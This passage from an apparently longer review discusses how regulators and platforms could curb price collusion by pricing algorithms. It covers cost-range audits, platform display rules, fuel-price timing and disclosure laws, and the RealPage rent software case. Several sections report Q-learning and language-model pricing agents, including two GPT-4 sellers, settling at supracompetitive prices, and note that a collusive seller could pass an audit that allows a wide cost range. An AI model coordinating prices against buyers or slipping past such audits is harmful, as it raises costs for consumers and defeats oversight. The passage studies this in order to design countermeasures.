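The audit's main weakness is that the regulator may not know a firm's costs. The audit passes a seller if any cost within an allowed range makes its prices look competitive. In the Calvano market, 1.78 would be the competitive price if unit costs were 1.35 instead of 1, so sellers colluding at 1.78 could pass if the regulator considered 1.35 plausible. Hartline and colleagues found this problem in simulations, where Q-learners had high regret when the auditor allowed only a narrow range of costs but low regret when the range was wide. The audit also covers a seller's behaviour over one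 period, so a pass is weak evidence of how the same program will behave with a new rival.

A rule against any useful exchange of information between algorithms could exclude programs that pass the audit. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that in some games, a broad class of algorithms with low swap regret will produce patterns of play that contain useful information. They constructed these games for the proof, so the conflict need not arise in every market.

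### Changing the market around the agents

Online platforms decide which sellers a shopper sees. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) proposes rules that favour cheaper sellers. One rule is based only on current prices, and a dynamic version also uses past prices.

Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* that these rules hinder collusion between Q-learners but restrict buyers to a single seller. This restriction can hurt buyers when products differ. The demand formula in the Calvano market implies that buyers choosing between two sellers at 1.78 would be better off with only one if it charged less than about 1.61. The single seller would have to charge 1.30 to make buyers as well off as two competing sellers would.

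Sivachandran and Paleja trained agents under the two rules and then moved them to the ordinary market, where buyers could see both sellers. The profit gain there was 0.07 for agents trained with the current-price rule and 0.04 for those trained with the dynamic rule, so the effect continued after the rules were removed. After training with the current-price rule, however, one seller charged 1.45 on average and the other 1.72.

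Brero and colleagues instead show buyers every seller whose price is at or below a threshold. They prove that if the threshold is just above cost, then in the only equilibrium all sellers price at or below it and buyers get almost the largest possible benefit. This goes further than restoring competition, since in the Calvano market, where the unit cost is 1, a threshold of 1.05 would leave each seller with about 11% of its competitive profit. If costs then rose to 1.06, no seller could be shown without losing money on each sale.

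To avoid this fragility, Brero and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find thresholds that depend on the sellers' current prices. The platform's program tries a rule while Q-learning sellers adapt to it, and its reward counts only how much buyers benefit once the sellers have adapted. The learned rules benefited buyers more than Johnson and colleagues' rules did, and they stayed effective when sellers' costs changed. The program could also learn these rules without seeing the sellers' Q-tables. Still, a platform that takes a percentage of each sale may not want prices as low as buyers would like.

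Garra added a third seller that set its price at random between 1.43 and 1.52. This lowered the competitive price for the two language models to 1.39, and they charged less than that, 1.33 with the profit prompt and 1.29 with the undercutting prompt. Part of the drop comes from having another competitor. The third seller's inability to learn to coordinate probably also mattered, since Keppo and colleagues' three patient sellers reached the cartel price. Someone would have to run the extra business, and at 1.33 the two original sellers would earn about 44% less than two competing sellers do without a third.

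### Would firms choose the harmful settings?

In most experiments, the researcher picks the settings for both sellers. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue that competing firms would not choose settings that lead to high prices, so strong collusion requires them to choose their settings jointly.

One study simulated two Q-learners selling identical products at seven possible prices. Each firm chose a learning rate, a fixed exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten options for each. The study ran all one million combinations 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, and counted profits earned during learning.

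In the only equilibrium, both firms chose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and random prices in about 28% of rounds. Prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Joint profits were highest when one firm used a patient, fast-learning agent that explored often and the other used a short-sighted, slow-learning agent that explored little. The short-sighted agent earned more, so the other firm would have had reason to change its settings.

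Carissimo and colleagues go too far in concluding that highly collusive prices are evidence of explicit collusion between designers. They kept exploration constant in every simulation, so they did not test the fading exploration used in most pricing experiments. They also charge firms for the cost of learning, which a firm could avoid by training its agent in a simulator. Conjeaud, who studied long-run profits and stateless agents, found that firms choosing exploration rates independently always earn more than they would by competing.

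Firms might also end up with harmful settings without discussing them. A vendor that supplies software to several competitors chooses settings for all of them, and may gain by raising their joint profits. Carissimo and colleagues note that platforms increasingly distribute pricing algorithms to their sellers and have a similar conflict of interest. Even without a vendor that wants high prices, firms may keep the same default settings or use the same language model. In a test by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 sellers with identical prompts reached high prices, although nobody had tuned the prompts for coordination.

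In Carissimo and colleagues' market, the most profitable combinations require the firms to use different settings, so shared defaults would not produce them. A vendor could assign different settings, but one client would earn less than the other and might leave.

Carissimo and colleagues also propose a test that compares real prices with the noisy prices from their equilibrium. It would flag two sellers who steadily charged the competitive price, because any pricing without noise counts as a departure from independently chosen settings. The swap-regret audit doesn't have this problem, and it works the same way whether a firm chose its own settings, bought them from a vendor or never changed the defaults.

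## What have regulators restricted, and what happened to prices?

Petrol stations provide much of the real-world evidence, because several governments have controlled when stations may change their prices and who can see them.

### One price change a day in Western Australia

Since January 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to make any price changes at the same time. Under the current rule, described in Consumer Protection WA's *FuelWatch and fuel prices*, every retailer submits its next day's prices by 2pm, the FuelWatch scheme publishes them by 2:30pm, and each price holds for 24 hours from 6am.

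Retailers therefore set each day's prices without knowing their rivals' prices for that day, but they can look up everything their rivals charged before. Byrne and de Roos (2019) point out in *Learning to Coordinate* that this closely matches the standard economic model of collusion, in which firms set prices simultaneously and monitor each other perfectly. The Calvano market has the same two features.

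Byrne and de Roos studied 1.6 million daily prices from stations in Perth, the state capital. Prices moved in cycles, as they often did in Klein's simulations. A typical station raised its price by about 11 cents a litre, then cut it by a little over one cent a day for about a week. Until April 2009, these increases fell on different days of the week. BP, the largest retailer, then used its own price changes to lead the others towards raising prices on Thursdays. From March 2010, the daily cuts also settled at about 2 cents. The new pattern was stable by August 2012.

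The average retail margin in Perth was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were rising across Australia, but Perth's rose by 3.49 cents more than those in other cities. Byrne and de Roos based that estimate on data from 2009 onwards. When they started the comparison in 2003, the difference was 1.00 cent.

FuelWatch had been running for nine years when margins rose sharply, so these figures don't measure the rule's effect, though they do show that retailers can learn to coordinate under it. Adams (2025), in *Impact of Post and Hold Regulation on Retail Petroleum Prices*, used the same data to estimate demand and concluded that margins between 2009 and 2012 were inconsistent with noncollusive pricing. This strengthens the case that the retailers coordinated, but it doesn't show what they would have charged without FuelWatch.

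The rule could have had the opposite effect. An Australian Senate inquiry (Parliament of Australia, 2008) considered the argument that locking prices for a day makes it riskier to lead an increase. The leader loses customers for a full day before rivals can follow, and it can't reverse the increase in the meantime. A large chain can probably withstand that loss more easily than an independent station, which may help explain why BP led. The inquiry also preferred to compare margins rather than pump prices, because Perth had only one refinery nearby and stricter fuel standards, while Queensland subsidised petrol.

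Conjeaud and colleagues think the academic evidence suggests that FuelWatch raised prices, though Australia's competition authority viewed the scheme more favourably. Based on their simulations, they argue against combining simultaneous price changes with full visibility. But timing mattered least in those simulations when agents saw their rival's current price. If the same holds for petrol, visibility is more likely than simultaneity to cause high margins. We can't separate the two effects in Perth because FuelWatch changed both at once.

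The retailers also learned much faster than Q-learners. The change in Perth took about 1,200 daily prices, compared with hundreds of thousands of rounds for Calvano and colleagues' agents. BP ran price experiments to signal its intentions, and its competitors could work out what it wanted, whereas Q-learners don't interpret prices as signals.

### Showing every price to drivers

Since 2013, Germany has required fuel stations to report every price change almost immediately to a government transparency unit, whose data drivers can see in apps. The rule did not require stations to change their prices at the same time.

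Conjeaud and colleagues describe the result as pro-competitive, citing *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026). An earlier version, *Whom to inform about prices?* (2023), compares two fuels whose buyers differed in how much they already knew about prices. In that version's model, disclosure lowers prices most when few buyers were informed beforehand. A station gains little from a price cut that drivers don't hear about, so informing them gives it more reason to cut prices.

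The pricing simulations leave out this benefit. The demand formula in the Calvano market assumes that every buyer already knows both prices, so publishing prices can only change what the sellers know. The German result is therefore compatible with the simulations in which hiding rivals' prices reduced coordination, but it shows what buyers could lose if a regulator hid prices from everyone.

Disclosure can also harm consumers outside a simulation. Luco's study of a similar scheme in Chile found that it weakened competition and raised station margins by 9%. In Germany, pricing software can read the same public data as drivers. The transparency unit was operating when margins rose at competing stations that had both adopted such software.

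### One price rise a day in Austria and Germany

Austria introduced a different timing limit in 2011, allowing stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. Germany followed on 1 April 2026. The German law, the *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), sets fines of up to €100,000 and also covers companies that dictate prices to station operators. Before the rule, German prices changed up to 22 times a day on average, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*.

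The first evaluation found higher petrol margins. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the 14 days before and after the change:

| Fuel | Estimated change in margin, with all controls | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol (E5) | +5.7 cents a litre | +3.2 to +8.3 |
| Diesel | +2.3 cents a litre | −2.6 to +7.3 |

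The diesel estimate is not statistically significant, but its interval is too wide to rule out an increase as large as the one for petrol. The evidence for petrol is stronger, though it depends on assuming that margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier path. The rule took effect at every German station on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. War in Iran had pushed up oil prices a month earlier, and Easter fell within the period. They adjusted for wholesale costs and holidays, but anything else that changed in early April could still distort the result. The effect was strongest immediately after the change and then faded.

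The average includes large differences between times of day, with margins falling between 4am and noon and rising between noon and midnight. Drivers who switched to mornings may have paid less than before, while those who had to fill up in the afternoon paid more. Jung and colleagues used posted prices rather than sales, so their estimate doesn't account for drivers who switched.

A limit on increases can raise prices by making cuts harder to undo. Suppose a station cuts its price by 5 cents at 3pm. Previously it could have reversed the cut an hour later, but under the new rule it must wait until noon the next day. The economist Justus Haucap told the German parliament that stations would have less reason to cut prices in the afternoon if the cuts also reduced their margins overnight, and suggested allowing increases in the evening instead. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided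 Price Regulation* (2026) models the German rule and finds that it does not necessarily lower prices and may raise them.

In Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations, sellers can raise and cut prices at the same moments. Under the German rule, all increases happen together while cuts remain staggered, so the simulations don't predict the rule's effect. Stations also have a reason to start high at noon, because a station that sets its price too low can't raise it until the next day.

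The Austrian evidence is less clear. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, report that some studies found benefits for consumers, others found higher margins, and a recent one found no significant effect on prices. Austria also has a second rule that Germany did not copy. Price-comparison apps may show only the cheapest half of stations, so a station has to keep its price low to appear in them. Haucap cites evidence that this increases competition. The rule resembles the platform rules that hindered collusion among Q-learners by showing buyers only the cheaper sellers. If the display rule lowers prices while the limit on increases raises them, studies of Austria's rules together could easily find no overall effect.

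The German rule made prices more predictable. The Federal Cartel Office's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) reports far fewer price swings. But prices had not fallen as hoped by September, when the upper chamber discussed whether to abolish the rule, according to n-tv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). The Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reports that most participants at a ministry roundtable favoured abolishing it.

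### A limit on the price itself

Germany may soon limit how much fuel stations can charge, as well as when they can raise prices. On 2 December 2026, the cabinet adopted a draft price cap that would include motorway stations, according to Rundschau Online's *Bundesregierung verschärft Regeln für Spritpreisdeckel* (2026). Under the economics ministry's earlier plan, officials would calculate a national maximum each working day from 4 January by adding fuel costs, a profit margin and taxes. Both chambers of parliament must still approve the measure, as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bundesregierung einigt sich über Spritpreisdeckel* reports.

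A cap removes the highest prices from the action set, but it also gives every seller the same target. Some of Bichler and colleagues' language-model sellers settled at the maximum. The ministry wants the German cap to be high enough for stations everywhere to cover their costs, so stations with low costs could earn large margins by pricing at the cap. The ministry expects the cap only to dampen price spikes.

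### Limits on competitors' data

Taking price data away from one competitor can raise prices for everyone. In Melbourne, six large petrol retailers tracked each other's prices on a private platform. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research linking the platform to coordinated pricing that raised margins by about 30% over seven years. After an antitrust settlement, one retailer lost access to the detailed price data while the others kept it. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that price competition then weakened.

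They explain this by arguing that a retailer with less information is more committed to its price. If it can't follow its rivals' prices hour by hour, it can't react to every change, so its rivals can predict its price more easily and have less reason to fear an immediate response if they charge more.

Unequal information had the opposite effect on Keppo and colleagues' language-model sellers and on Ye's less patient Q-learners. These simulations had only two sellers. In Melbourne, the other large retailers could still follow each other closely, and all of them had years of experience with the retailer that lost access.

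In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords, over data that competing landlords share through the company. According to Hartline and colleagues, the case rests on the claim that the software gave landlords a hidden way to communicate. This theory would not cover two agents that learned to charge high prices from public data alone.

In November 2025, the U.S. Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, subject to a federal court's approval. It would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. The company could still train its models on such data, but only if the data were at least 12 months old.

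Limiting software to year-old data makes retaliation harder, because the data would not include a rival's latest rent cut. Averaged prices also worked against retaliation in Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations. The software could still use old data to learn about demand. But landlords' programs could keep watching advertised rents, and many landlords could still use the same software.

City and state laws differ in which data and industries they cover:

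| Place | What the law restricts | Year enacted |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data | 2024 |
| New York State | Software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents | 2025 |
| California | Shared pricing algorithms in any industry, if they form part of a conspiracy or if someone coerces others to adopt the recommended price | 2025 |

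San Francisco's ordinance still lets a landlord use rent-setting software that relies on the landlord's own records and public listings. Hartline and colleagues overstate its scope when they describe it as a ban on all algorithmic rent-setting, and they object that it also excludes software that would increase competition. New York's law took effect in December 2025 and California's in January 2026. Many leases last a year, so any effect on average rents would take time to appear.

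These laws mainly address software or data that competitors share. They would do little to restrict the setup used in most pricing experiments, where each seller runs its own agent and sees only public prices.

### Larger and smaller price steps

Stock exchanges allow a cleaner test, because a regulator can change the tick size for some stocks and not others. From 2016 to 2018, the US Tick Size Pilot raised the tick from 1 cent to 5 cents for the stocks of about 1,200 smaller companies. A comparison group kept the 1-cent tick.

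The gap between buying and selling prices widened for shares with the larger step. A gap of 2 cents, for example, had to widen to at least 5, so buying 100 shares and immediately selling them cost at least $5 instead of $2. Traders also offered larger quantities at each price, which can help people placing large orders.

In September 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission instead approved smaller price steps, of half a cent, for shares that already had a very small gap between buying and selling prices. It later postponed the start.

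Like the evidence from Oslo, the pilot supports Cartea and colleagues' finding that a large tick obstructs competition. Human sellers complicate this comparison less, because computer programs place most orders on US exchanges. But a wider gap doesn't show that those programs learned to coordinate, since a large tick can by itself make undercutting unprofitable.

The results may not carry over to online shops. A company's shares are identical, so traders can easily switch to whoever offers the best price, whereas shops often sell products that differ, as in the Calvano market.
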